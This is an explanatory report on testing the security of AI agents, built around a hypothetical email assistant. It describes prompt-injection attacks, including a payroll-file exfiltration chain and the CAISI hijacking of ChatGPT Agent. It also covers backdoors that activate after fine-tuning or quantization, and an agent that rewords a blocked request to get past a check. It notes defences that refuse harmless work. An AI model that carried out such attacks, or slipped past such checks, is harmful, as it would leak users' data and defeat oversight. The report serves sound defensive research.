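Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) scores. Most models became more secure when they reasoned before answering, although two very small ones became less secure. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to do better, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th. Closed models generally beat open ones, but the comparison is uneven because providers often run extra safeguards around closed models. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model today.

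The method has remained more useful than the ranking of models, as long as testers use strong attacks. The 210 selected attacks scored an average of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the weaker set that Bazinska and colleagues made public. Developers also need snapshots of their own product. When the researchers wrote ten new snapshots and had a language model adapt the attacks to them, the new ranking correlated at 0.75 with the original. That is a fairly close match, but a model could still do well in the benchmark and badly in a particular product.

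For the email assistant, the team writes a snapshot in which the user has asked for a summary of the morning's mail and one message is malicious. The team tries 20 malicious emails, 50 times each, and the model proposes to send private information in 30 of the 1,000 runs. The average success rate is 3%. But if all 30 successes came from one email, that email worked 60% of the time, and an attacker would use that one.

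A snapshot starts with the malicious text already in the model's context, so it can't show how likely the system is to retrieve that text, as Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge. If the finished document store retrieved the strongest email for 40% of relevant requests, and the model proposed a forbidden message in 60% of the cases where that email was in its context, it would propose one for 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of relevant requests. The team can measure the 60% with a snapshot, but it can't measure the 40% until it has a document store. The snapshot also leaves out any check that might block the call and anything the assistant does afterwards.

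For attacks that need several steps, Bazinska and colleagues suggest writing a snapshot for each step and taking the lowest score as a lower bound on the overall risk. However, the lowest score can overstate the risk from such an attack. If an attack needs two independent steps that each succeed half the time, the lowest score is 50%, but the attack works only 25% of the time.

### Simulating the missing tools and data

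To test a whole task, the team needs something that responds when the model calls a tool. The simplest stand-in returns a fixed reply, such as a notice that an email was sent. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that real email work is more complicated, because an agent may have to search, open, extract, draft and send in turn. A programmed sandbox can keep track of a simulated mailbox, so testers can inspect what the agent changed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) cites AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, as an example of this approach.

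Testers can also use a second language model to simulate the tools. In ToolEmu (2024), Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), this cut evaluation time from about eight hours to 15 minutes, and human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks. Nearly a third were therefore false alarms, and the 68.8% figure does not cover failures that the simulation missed.

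In *SynthTools* (2025), tools simulated by a model gave responses that matched those of programmed tools in 151 of 161 calls. Most mismatches involved the order of operations, such as whether the tool checked the caller's identity before or after checking the request. The order may hardly matter in a test of usefulness, but in a security test it can determine what an unauthorised caller learns from an error message.

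*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions with the real tools. Simulations built only from documentation returned generic errors instead of the service's own codes and formats. The email team can't avoid this problem, because a tool that doesn't exist has no recorded behaviour to copy.

Measuring how much such differences change test results is harder. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran four OpenAI models on the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 13.8% of simulated runs and 11.6% of real ones. The difference of 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 5.6) was within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance. For GPT-4.1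 alone, however, the rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools, and Gurram could not rule out a difference larger than the margin. The overall result is evidence that a simulation can preserve one kind of behaviour, but the experiment did not include attacks.

*STAC* (2025) tested an attack that combines harmless-looking tool calls into a damaging sequence. The attack succeeded 95.1% of the time in simulated environments and 35.5% of the time on 32 tasks with real tools. But the attacker could see the whole simulated environment and only the descriptions of the real tools, and the tasks also differed, so these figures don't show how much of the gap came from the simulation.

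In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave an agent live test accounts for Gmail and several chat services, along with a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance. They tested five models with 169 attacks, and the success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% depending on the model. They argue that a simulated mailbox may miss the effects of contacts, attachments, authorisation and actual delivery. This is plausible, but their success rates alone do not show whether a simulation would have given different results.

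The test software can cause larger errors than an unrealistic tool. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a prompt-injection benchmark with 43 attacks. The software inserted an attack only if a description matched one of four fixed phrases, and otherwise ran the task without it, so 39 attacks never reached the model. The software still counted them as trials. It also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking the contents of each tool call, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

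In that case the scoring mistake made the agents look much less secure than they were. Undelivered attacks can easily make a system look more secure than it is. So can a model that fails to use its tools, because a model that never calls the mail tool will pass every test for misuse of that tool. Gurram found that Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs through one interface and 93.5% through another.

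The email team can prevent most of these errors with the checks that Shaw recommends. Before each run, the software checks that the malicious email is in the simulated mailbox, that the user's task will lead the assistant to read it, and that the task is possible with the tools provided. The team counts an attack as successful only if it results in a message with the recipient or contents the attacker chose. The team also keeps a full record of every run.

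If the assistant then resists the attacks, the team can claim that it resisted them over complete tasks in this simulated mailbox. The claim extends to the real product only if the real tools behave like the simulated ones in the ways that affect the attack. Long-term memory needs its own test, because a simulation that resets for each task can't reveal an attack that plants a false note in one session and exploits it in a later one. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) identifies this as a gap in existing benchmarks.

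### Assuming the worst

Snapshots and simulations only sample the model's outputs, so an attacker may find one that the testers did not see. The team can avoid this problem by leaving the model out and assuming that the attacker chooses every output. It then works out what the rest of the system would allow. If *U* is the set of all possible outputs, the team tries to show that

for every *u* in *U*, if the permission check allows *u*, then the effect of *u* is acceptable.

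A single counterexample disproves the claim, however unlikely the real model would be to produce it.

Shaw's description of prompt-injection defences shows why this is useful. Developers who build on another company's model can't control how it responds to a malicious email, but they can inspect each tool call before it runs. Shaw tests such checks with real models, but a team could also test them with arbitrary outputs in place of the model's. The team would need the check's code, each tool's specification and a list of unacceptable effects. Its engineers would read the code and run it on many generated calls, including malformed calls and calls with several recipients. This works best if the check is conventional software rather than another language model.

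The email team finds that its permission check rejects every call with an outside recipient, whichever model is in use. But the check would let an attacker who controlled the model send the payroll file to every employee. The design review had already found this gap, and the team now has a specific call that demonstrates it. The team could close the gap by requiring the user to approve each message.

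Testers can make similar assumptions about other missing parts, such as that the attacker wrote every stored document or that the user approves every message without reading it. Testing without the input filter covers the worst case only if the filter would do nothing except block text, because a filter that rewrites emails could introduce new problems.

Worst-case results can be too pessimistic because they are the same whether or not the model usually resists attacks. Almost any assistant that can write to colleagues could do some harm under an attacker's control, so a team that insisted on passing every such test might end up with a useless product. The results can also be too optimistic if the team overlooks a way for information to leave the system. The model might leak information through a link in its reply to the user, without calling the mail tool, or the check might approve an internal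 address that forwards its mail outside the company.

### What the team can claim before the mail tool exists

Suppose the team has used all four methods, and the assistant resisted every attack in the simulated mailbox.

| Status | Claim | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Established | The design lets a stranger's email reach a model that can call the mail tool | Design review |
| Established | The model proposed a forbidden message in 30 of 1,000 runs at one frozen moment | Snapshot test with 20 malicious emails and a draft tool description |
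| Established | The current permission check rejects every call with an outside recipient | Code inspection and tests that assume the attacker controls the model |
| Established | The check allows private data to go to the wrong colleague | A counterexample from the worst-case test |
| Conditional on a stand-in | The assistant resists the tested attacks over complete tasks | The real mailbox and mail tool must behave like the simulated ones |
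| Conditional on a stand-in | The assistant cannot send mail outside the company | The real tool must obey the check, and no address or other feature may provide a way around it |
| Untested | How often the document store will retrieve a malicious email | The finished store, with realistic mail |
| Untested | Whether false notes in memory lead to a breach weeks later | Working memory, and tests that span several sessions |
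| Untested | Whether the finished assistant resists attackers who study it and adapt | The complete assistant, and attackers who can try repeatedly |

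## Why parts that pass their tests can form an insecure system

Even if the email team finishes the missing parts, and the filter, the model and the permission check each pass their own tests, the team can't conclude that the assistant is secure. Some security properties can hold for every part of a system but not for the whole system. Computer security researchers discovered this in the 1980s while studying machines that held both secret and public information.

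### An old result about information flow

Designers of those machines wanted to guarantee that people who saw only the public outputs would learn nothing about the secret inputs. One version of this guarantee, noninterference, requires that nothing secret users do affects what public users see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether such guarantees still hold when designers join systems. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties*, traces the problem to McCullough's work from 1987. Noninterference can fail when there is feedback, meaning a loop that carries a part's output back to it as input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when there is no feedback.

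A standard teaching example uses a small encryption device. The device combines bits with an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. It works in three steps:

1. It picks a random bit *R* and sends it out on a secret channel.
2. It receives two secret bits, *S* and *T*.
3. It publishes *S* ⊕ *T* ⊕ *R*.

Because *R* is random, the published bit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever *S* and *T* are, so a public reader learns nothing about them. Now an engineer connects the secret output to the second secret input, so that *T* equals *R*. The wire looks harmless because it runs from one secret channel to another. The device itself works as it did before, but it now publishes *S* ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R*, which equals *S* because the two copies of *R* cancel out.

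McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which properties still hold when systems are connected in different ways. The table gives his results for two systems that have the same property.

| Property | Meaning | One system feeds the next | The systems form a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret activity can occur alongside any possible public activity | Survives | Survives |
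| Noninference | Deleting all secret activity from a possible run leaves another possible run | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Any secret inputs can occur alongside any possible public activity, though the secret outputs may differ | Survives | Depends on the systems |
| Generalized noninference | The same public activity could occur with no secret inputs, though the secret outputs may differ | Survives | Depends on the systems |

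The encryption device satisfies generalized noninterference, because for any *S*, *T* and published bit, some value of *R* would produce that bit, but it lacks separability, because *S*, *T* and *R* together determine the published bit. A designer who insisted on separability would have rejected the device before anyone connected it. But separability also forbids public activity to affect secret activity, so it would rule out an email assistant, which has to let strangers' emails affect what it tells its user.

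These guarantees are also hard to test, because no single run can confirm them. A log can show whether a message went outside the company, but it can't show whether outsiders could learn anything from the run, because that depends on what else the system might have done. McLean gives the example of a system that can behave in every possible way, so its public output reveals nothing about its secret input. If engineers remove behaviours until the public output always repeats the secret input, the system leaks everything, even though every remaining run was possible before. An update that makes a system more predictable can therefore create a leak.

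The problem also affects practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow, which enforce a weaker form of noninterference. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that two programs can each satisfy this property and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel and each regularly gets a turn.

Nobody can show that a language model satisfies any of these definitions, so the theorems do not establish whether a particular assistant is secure. But they give the email team a reason to look for loops in which the assistant's output affects its later input. A note the assistant saves today becomes input tomorrow, and a message it sends may lead to a reply that it reads.

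### Promises that depend on other promises

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to draw conclusions about a whole system from its parts. Each part has a guarantee *G* that holds if an assumption *A* holds. Engineers can combine these guarantees if every assumption follows from another part's guarantee or from a known fact about the surroundings.

The security argument can become circular when parts depend on each other. Suppose the model is guaranteed to write no malicious notes if its memory returns none, and the memory is guaranteed to return none if the model writes none. Both guarantees still hold if both parts go wrong at the same moment, so the engineers also have to show that the memory starts clean and that each part can go wrong only after the other has.

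McLean points out that Abadi and Lamport's rule for combining such promises covers only properties that can be judged one run at a time. The rule can support a claim that the assistant never mails an outsider, but not a claim that outsiders can learn nothing about the user's private mail.

Even the simpler kind of claim fails if an assumption is false or nobody has written it down. Three parts of the email assistant might have these promises:

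| Part | Assumption | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Later parts will remember that a stranger wrote the text | No approved email contains a known form of attack |
| Model | The filter has removed any malicious instructions | The summary accurately reports what the email asks for |
| Permission check | The user is the source of the request | Only colleagues receive mail |

A stranger emails the user to say that the annual pay review is due and the whole sales team needs the payroll file today. The filter searches the email for commands aimed at an AI system, finds none and approves it. The model summarises the email as "The sales team needs the payroll file today" and saves that line in a task list. That afternoon, the user asks the assistant to complete the tasks on the list, and the model proposes to send the file. The permission check receives the summary and the proposed message,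 finds that all the recipients are colleagues and allows it.

All three parts worked as specified. The filter approved no known attack, the summary was accurate, and only colleagues received the file. But the permission check relied on the request coming from the user, and no other part guaranteed that. The email's outside origin was available to the filter but missing from the model's summary.

Better rules inside the permission check would not have helped, because the check would have received identical input if the user had typed the same line into the task list. Any rule would have blocked both requests or allowed both. The team has to pass the line's source to the check, or ask the user to confirm the message.

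Testers can find such gaps by listing each part's assumptions and breaking them one at a time. When they try sending the permission check a request from a stranger, they will find that the request has nowhere to record who made it. Tests of the check alone would probably miss this, because the testers would write the requests themselves and assume that a user had made them.

### How much extra layers help

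Developers often add more safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of attacks in a blind spot common to all three safeguards, such as emails in a language that none of them handles. Each safeguard also misses a share *r* of the other attacks, independently of the others. If each still misses 10% overall, then *r* = (0.1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*), and the share that all three miss is

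*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*³.

| Attacks in the common blind spot | Attacks that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% blind spot makes the combined miss rate about 11 times as high as it would be if the misses were independent. The rate can be far higher against an attacker who keeps trying, because someone who finds the blind spot will use it every time.

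To measure the overlap, testers have to run every attack against every safeguard, including attacks an earlier safeguard has already blocked. If the three safeguards failed independently, about one attack in a test of 1,000 would get past them all. If 30 get past, the safeguards have a common weakness. In the public email challenge described earlier, for example, the detector's catch rate for prompts that fooled the model may have been quite different from its rate for all attacks.

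Safeguards are more likely to fail together if developers trained them on the same examples, or if a model judges its own output. A classifier and a permission check written in conventional code have less in common, though the same missing information can make both fail.

Attackers can also combine several weaknesses in one attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes a malicious instruction that reaches the model through a retrieved document, evades detection because it contains unusual characters, exposes the system prompt and then triggers a tool with too much authority. The paper argues that defences against single attacks rarely work well together.

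### The weakness in ChatGPT Agent

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found a combination of this kind in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product that could browse websites and operate a virtual computer for its user. CAISI and OpenAI published accounts of the weakness that September.

CAISI's testers found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The testers then got past those protections by combining conventional software flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that takes over an agent's actions. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one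 business day of CAISI's report.

The testers' first impression shows how separate assessments can go wrong. Software specialists might have given the flaws a low priority because of the other protections, while specialists in prompt injection might have expected the same protections to contain a hijacked agent. CAISI found the danger because its testers combined the two kinds of attack.

### Keeping security information attached to a request

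*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes a way to stop information such as "an outsider wrote this" from getting lost. It calls such a loss a security-context discontinuity, a term that covers any case in which a fact needed to justify an action disappears, weakens, changes meaning, is changed without authority or goes out of date before the action happens.

A simple example is a payment. A policy check approves a transfer of 5,000 to an account listed as "merchant 9". An adapter then has to replace that name with a bank account number, but an attacker who controls the adapter inserts a different account. The adapter signs the result with a valid signature. A check against the list of permitted tools also passes, because the action is still a payment. If the system issues its final permit after the substitution, the permit covers the transfer to the attacker. The system has no evidence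 that the account belongs to merchant 9.

Zheng and Yang give seven conditions that together make a combination of controls safe. For the email assistant, they would mean roughly the following:

| Condition | Requirement for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | The request comes from a verified user, and a trusted authority limits what it can permit |
| Compatible contracts | An earlier part guarantees whatever a later part assumes |
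| Continuity | Independent evidence supports any change to a recipient or attachment |
| No added authority | Summarising or storing a stranger's words never turns them into a user's instruction |
| Exact binding | The approval covers exactly the message that the mail tool sends |
| Freshness | The mail tool confirms, just before sending, that the approval is still valid and unused |
| Complete mediation | Every route by which the assistant could send data passes through the final check |

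They prove that under these conditions every protected action has a valid record linking it to an authorised request, even if an attacker controls the model completely. The proof depends on sound cryptography and on several trusted components, including the final check and the directory that matches names to accounts. If the directory matches a name to the wrong account, the system will enforce that match.

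The prototype was tested against 32 types of fault in each of four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variants of each combination. None of the 2,560 attacks caused a harmful action. The best of the incomplete designs checked the request against policy at the start and required a permit for the exact action at the end, but did not verify what happened in between. It failed in 65.6% of attacks. A design that checked only whether the tool was on an approved list failed every time.

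Zheng and Yang also removed protections one at a time, using one attack from each of the 128 combinations of fault and setting. Without records of where each value came from, 24 attacks succeeded, and 24 succeeded when some actions could bypass the final check. Removing the rule against increasing authority let no attacks through, because other protections caught them. Such experiments show where safeguards overlap, although that rule might have been essential against a different set of attacks.

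The zero is a conformance result, not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The 20 variants of each fault differ mainly in details such as names and amounts, and Zheng and Yang designed both the faults and the defence. They ran no language model because they assumed that the attacker already controls it, as in the worst-case tests in the previous section.

The effect on usefulness is also uncertain. The prototype completed all 700 harmless tasks, but the test had supplied signed approvals for the outside data used in 300 of them. Another 200 tasks had no such approval, and the prototype correctly stopped each for review. In a real office, a person or trusted program would have to approve each outside value that affects a protected action, and the tests did not measure how much work that would take. The whole process took little computing time, with a median of 7.17 milliseconds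 excluding the model and network.

### Checking authority and data together

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on three existing agent systems. AGATE separately checks whether someone with authority permitted an action and where the action's data came from. In one example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into an internet address record. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, but the value is a secret credential, and the person who controls the internet domain can then read it.

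AGATE keeps a ledger of approvals from outside the conversation. By default, an approval covers one exact request, expires after 30 minutes and allows three uses. If a stranger's document claims that the user has approved something, the claim does not enter the ledger. AGATE tracks data by recording fragments of the text that the agent reads and looking for them in the agent's later actions. Conventional code makes these decisions without using a language model.

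Zhang and colleagues collected 153 attack chains that they tried on agents. Many of the trials ran without AGATE, so 153 is not the number of attacks it stopped. In one set of trials, where the wording made the attack clear, agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs (26%). In another, which disguised the attack as routine work, they carried it out in 23 of 52 (44%). The two sets used different tasks and scoring procedures, so the disguise may not explain the whole difference.

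The researchers tried 12 business tasks under different lists of permitted tools, with AGATE enforcing its rules. AGATE refused five requests for lack of authority when the list contained 22 tools, and 11 requests when the list was empty. The researchers did not measure whether agents could still finish harmless work with an empty list.

One attack exposed a weakness in AGATE's text matching. An agent's memory contained a false note that the user had given standing permission to delete mail. AGATE blocked the agent's first request because its contents matched an untrusted source. The agent then reworded the request, and the second attempt reached the simulated deletion tool. The payroll attack on the email assistant could succeed in a similar way, because a summary may contain few exact fragments of the original email.

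AGATE also interrupted legitimate work, refusing at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Of the eight refusals, five involved reasonable reuse of text, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. An agent might still have completed some of the six tasks, so six of 11 is not a failure rate.

The experiments show that such checks can run on existing agents, but not how much they reduce successful attacks. AGATE could block actions on one platform but only recorded them on another, so comparing the two would mix the effect of blocking with other differences. A defence against combined attacks most needs to reach the same verdict however an attacker divides a harmful task into steps. Zhang and colleagues hope that AGATE will do this, but they have not yet tested it in a controlled way.

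Zheng and Yang's CONTINUITY requires evidence for each important value and stops when the evidence is missing, which could interrupt a lot of ordinary work. AGATE makes the opposite compromise. It can infer where a value came from without the cooperation of every component, but it cannot do so after the model rewrites the text.

### What present defences leave out

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that developers keep adding defences without first defining what a secure agent would do. They propose that everything an agent does, from interpreting a request to running a tool, should faithfully carry out the user's intent. They call this intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four properties:

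- **Instruction integrity:** every action follows from an authenticated user's instruction, or from outside text that the user asked the agent to follow.
- **Data flow integrity:** sensitive data goes only where the rules allow.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant persuasion in outside material does not change the agent's decisions.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool or add-on does only what its description promises.

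The framework by Siu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, treats tools as trustworthy. Qu and colleagues drop that assumption because users of agents such as the open-source OpenClaw install add-ons from strangers. They cite an audit of 42,447 add-ons in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

They then rated 11 defences and found that none covered all four properties. CaMeL, for example, plans its tool calls from the user's request before outside text can influence the plan, and tracks where data may go. They rated it as fully enforcing instruction and data flow integrity, but as offering no protection for judgment or against a dishonest tool. The five defences built for OpenClaw limit what add-ons can do, but a malicious add-on can still misuse the access it has. These ratings come from reading the designs rather than attacking them, so they are most useful as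 a list of gaps for testers to investigate.

Combining CaMeL with a sandbox for add-ons would cover more than either alone, but could still leave gaps. For instance, the sandbox might let an add-on contact its supplier, while CaMeL relies on the add-on not sending the user's data there. The team would still have to check each defence's assumptions against what the other guarantees.

### What separation can guarantee

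Security by design can still help prevent failures that arise when parts are combined. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on keeping an agent's user input, tools, actions, fellow agents and environment apart. Much of this work separates the model that plans from the software that acts, and enforces the separation in code instead of instructing the model to maintain it.

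For the email assistant, conventional code could accept recipients only from the user's own request. If all outgoing data must pass through that code, a stranger's email can't add a recipient, however persuasive it is and whichever model reads it. This is stronger than a low attack success rate because it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

Such guarantees apply only to the routes that engineers have found and closed. When Zhang and colleagues restricted one way for an agent to run commands, the number of attack chains that worked by using its ability to read files rose from three to eight. Without a matched comparison, they could not show that the restriction caused the rise, but the result is a reason to test whether any of the agent's tools can lead to the same harm.

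Strict separation also makes some tasks impossible. If the user says "do whatever the accountant's email asks", the assistant can't plan its actions without reading the email. The team can let the email influence the plan, which makes attacks through the email possible again, or have the assistant ask the user to approve each step.

A tool can still misuse access that it needs, and a trusted source can supply false information. Information can also leak through the timing of actions or the wording of permitted messages, and Zheng and Yang exclude these leaks from their guarantee. To rule them out, the team would need something close to the information-flow guarantees that McCullough and McLean studied, which are hard to preserve when parts are connected.

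Judgment is harder still to protect by separation, because the assistant has to read the material it is judging. If a user asks whether an invoice looks genuine, a fraudster can write one that persuades the model to say yes. The assistant takes no forbidden action, and the user makes the payment. Qu and colleagues express the missing property as

*J*(*q*, *d*′) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *q* is the user's request, *d* is the original material, *d*′ is the same material with irrelevant persuasion added, and *J* is the agent's decision. Testers can look for violations by comparing the assistant's decisions on pairs of invoices that differ only in their persuasive wording.

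## Changes between the tested model and the running system

Suppose the email team has connected every part of the assistant, attacked the whole system and fixed the faults it found. Before launch, the team still plans to fine-tune the model on office correspondence, compress it to run on cheaper machines and move it to faster serving software. After launch, the model's provider may alter it, suppliers may alter the tools, and the document store will grow every hour. Any of these changes can accidentally weaken the assistant. An attacker can also prepare a model that passes inspection and misbehaves only after a particular change.

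### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach the assistant a company's writing style. It adjusts weights that the model also uses for other purposes, so it can change the model's behavior on subjects well outside those the examples cover.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how harmless training examples can weaken a model's refusals. It attributes the effect to examples with innocent requests that sound dangerous. If the model would refuse such a request and the example answers it helpfully, training pushes the model from refusing towards complying. That push may carry over to requests that really are harmful.

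They took 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and used a program to reword each instruction so that the model was more likely to refuse it, but left the harmless answers unchanged. After fine-tuning three models for 300 steps, they sent the models the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark. Another model scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

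| Model | Average score after original harmless examples | After reworded harmless examples | After harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The original examples barely weakened the refusals, but the reworded ones weakened them considerably in all three models. Screening the data would not have revealed the problem, because Llama Guard, a model that checks text for harmful content, flagged none of the reworded examples. Everyday use might not have revealed it either, because the fine-tuned 8B model refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% before fine-tuning.

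A response that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still be of little use to a criminal. When all 1,000 examples were reworded, 94% of responses to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but the average harm score was only 2.47. Mixing in up to 2,000 ordinary chat-summary or school mathematics examples lowered the score to between 1.53 and 2.43, though at least 79% of responses still contained no refusal phrase in all but one mixture.

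In a simpler experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted four alarming keywords into each harmless instruction. When the keywords were scattered through the text, the 8B model refused 91% of the instructions before fine-tuning and failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests afterwards. When the same keywords were in a block at the end, it refused 94% of the instructions before fine-tuning but failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests afterwards. The model had apparently learned to ignore the block, which left its other refusals intact. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only large differences like this one are reliable.

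Few companies would produce such data by chance, but developers might create something similar when they correct a model that refuses too often. If the model won't "kill the Friday meeting", they may add that request to the training data with a helpful answer. Wang and colleagues did not test such ordinary corrections, but their results are a good reason to repeat jailbreak tests after making them.

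Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also do more damage than the table shows. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B on four harmless datasets for 2,000 steps. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 4.4% to between 11.0% and 42.7%, with the largest rise after training on programming examples. They trained for longer than Wang and colleagues and used different data and scoring, so it isn't clear which difference explains the worse result.

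### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

In their main experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues built an attack by training models to behave normally when published and misbehave once a user fine-tuned them. To do this, they repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and adjusted the model according to the result. They did not need to know what data the user would choose.

Their altered Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, slightly fewer than the original model. After fine-tuning on the same four harmless datasets, it complied with between 55.5% and 94.7%. In another test, they planted an advertisement in Phi-2. The advertisement appeared in 0.3% of responses before fine-tuning and 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics. A user who checked only whether the model had improved at mathematics would probably not have noticed the advertisement.

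The attack's success varied a lot with the fine-tuning method and data, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to the user's choices. In the advertising test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning all the weights on medical questions activated the advertisement in 43.6% of responses. This fell to 8.8% when they trained only a small set of added weights, and to 0.4% with a different method of updating the weights. Fine-tuning on general instructions usually failed to activate the advertisement. An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people to adapt could still succeed even if the attack worked for only some of them.

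An earlier paper, *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), describes a backdoor that an attacker suppresses before release and that the user's fine-tuning reactivates. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies a similar method to vision encoders, models that convert images into a form other programs can use. The evidence for language models is limited to small ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Gloaguen and colleagues tested models of no more than 3 billion parameters and that the attack needs a lot of computing power.

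The simplest defence is to test the model again after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the planted behaviour emerged within a few hundred steps, so a user could catch it early. They also suggest quantizing the model or adding random noise to its weights, which takes little computation and can bring out hidden behaviour before fine-tuning. Both defences work only if the testers look for the right behaviour, since jailbreak prompts, for example, would not reveal a planted advertisement.

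### Quantization

Developers often store each weight of a large model in 16 bits. Quantization reduces this to 8 or 4 bits so that the model needs less memory. In a simple version, with a step size *s*, each weight *w* becomes

*Q*(*w*) = *s* × round(*w*/*s*).

If *s* is 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3. Each change is small, but rounding alters billions of weights at once, and the combined effect can reverse a close decision.

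The accidental damage from quantization depends on the method. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, measured it in published models before attacking them. A content-moderation model wrongly labelled 7.33% of unsafe texts as safe at full precision, and between 6.67% and 10.00% under five methods of 4-bit quantization. For a model that classified the tone of financial news, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a measure out of 100, stayed at about 95 under three of the methods but fell to about 79 under the other two.

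An attacker can also exploit the rounding to publish a well-behaved model whose quantized version is malicious. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same quantized model. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated the attack on image classifiers. On a standard set of small pictures, the backdoor worked 9–29% of the time at full precision and 96–100% of the time after 4-bit quantization. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated the effect, with a success rate above 90% at 8 bits. Kazuki Egashira and others extended the attack to language models in 2024.

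Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, tried it on two models that translate English into Ukrainian. They planted a fault that swapped friend and enemy in military messages, then tested the models on 1,000 invented messages. The table gives the share of friend-or-enemy terms that the models swapped.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit (NF4 method) |
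|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 0% | 55.96% | 82.27% |
| M2M100 | 0% | 83.32% | 85.02% |

A tester who examined only the full-precision models would have found no swaps. But the attack lowered translation quality at full precision by 5–6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, so a strict quality check could have raised suspicion. The messages came from templates with a small vocabulary, which may have made the swaps easier to plant than in real messages.

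The attack also worked less well when the attacker guessed the user's quantization method wrong. When Dardini and colleagues designed it for 8-bit quantization but then used the 4-bit NF4 method, the swap rate fell from 86.44% to 5.46% for M2M100, but only from 83.99% to 46.33% for NLLB-200. Choosing an unexpected method may therefore help, but a user can't rely on it.

### Pruning

Pruning sets the less important weights to zero so that a model takes less memory or runs faster. A pruning program scores each weight, often by running the model on sample text, and removes those with the lowest scores. The samples are usually ordinary prose, so weights that matter mainly for refusing rare, harmful requests may appear unimportant.

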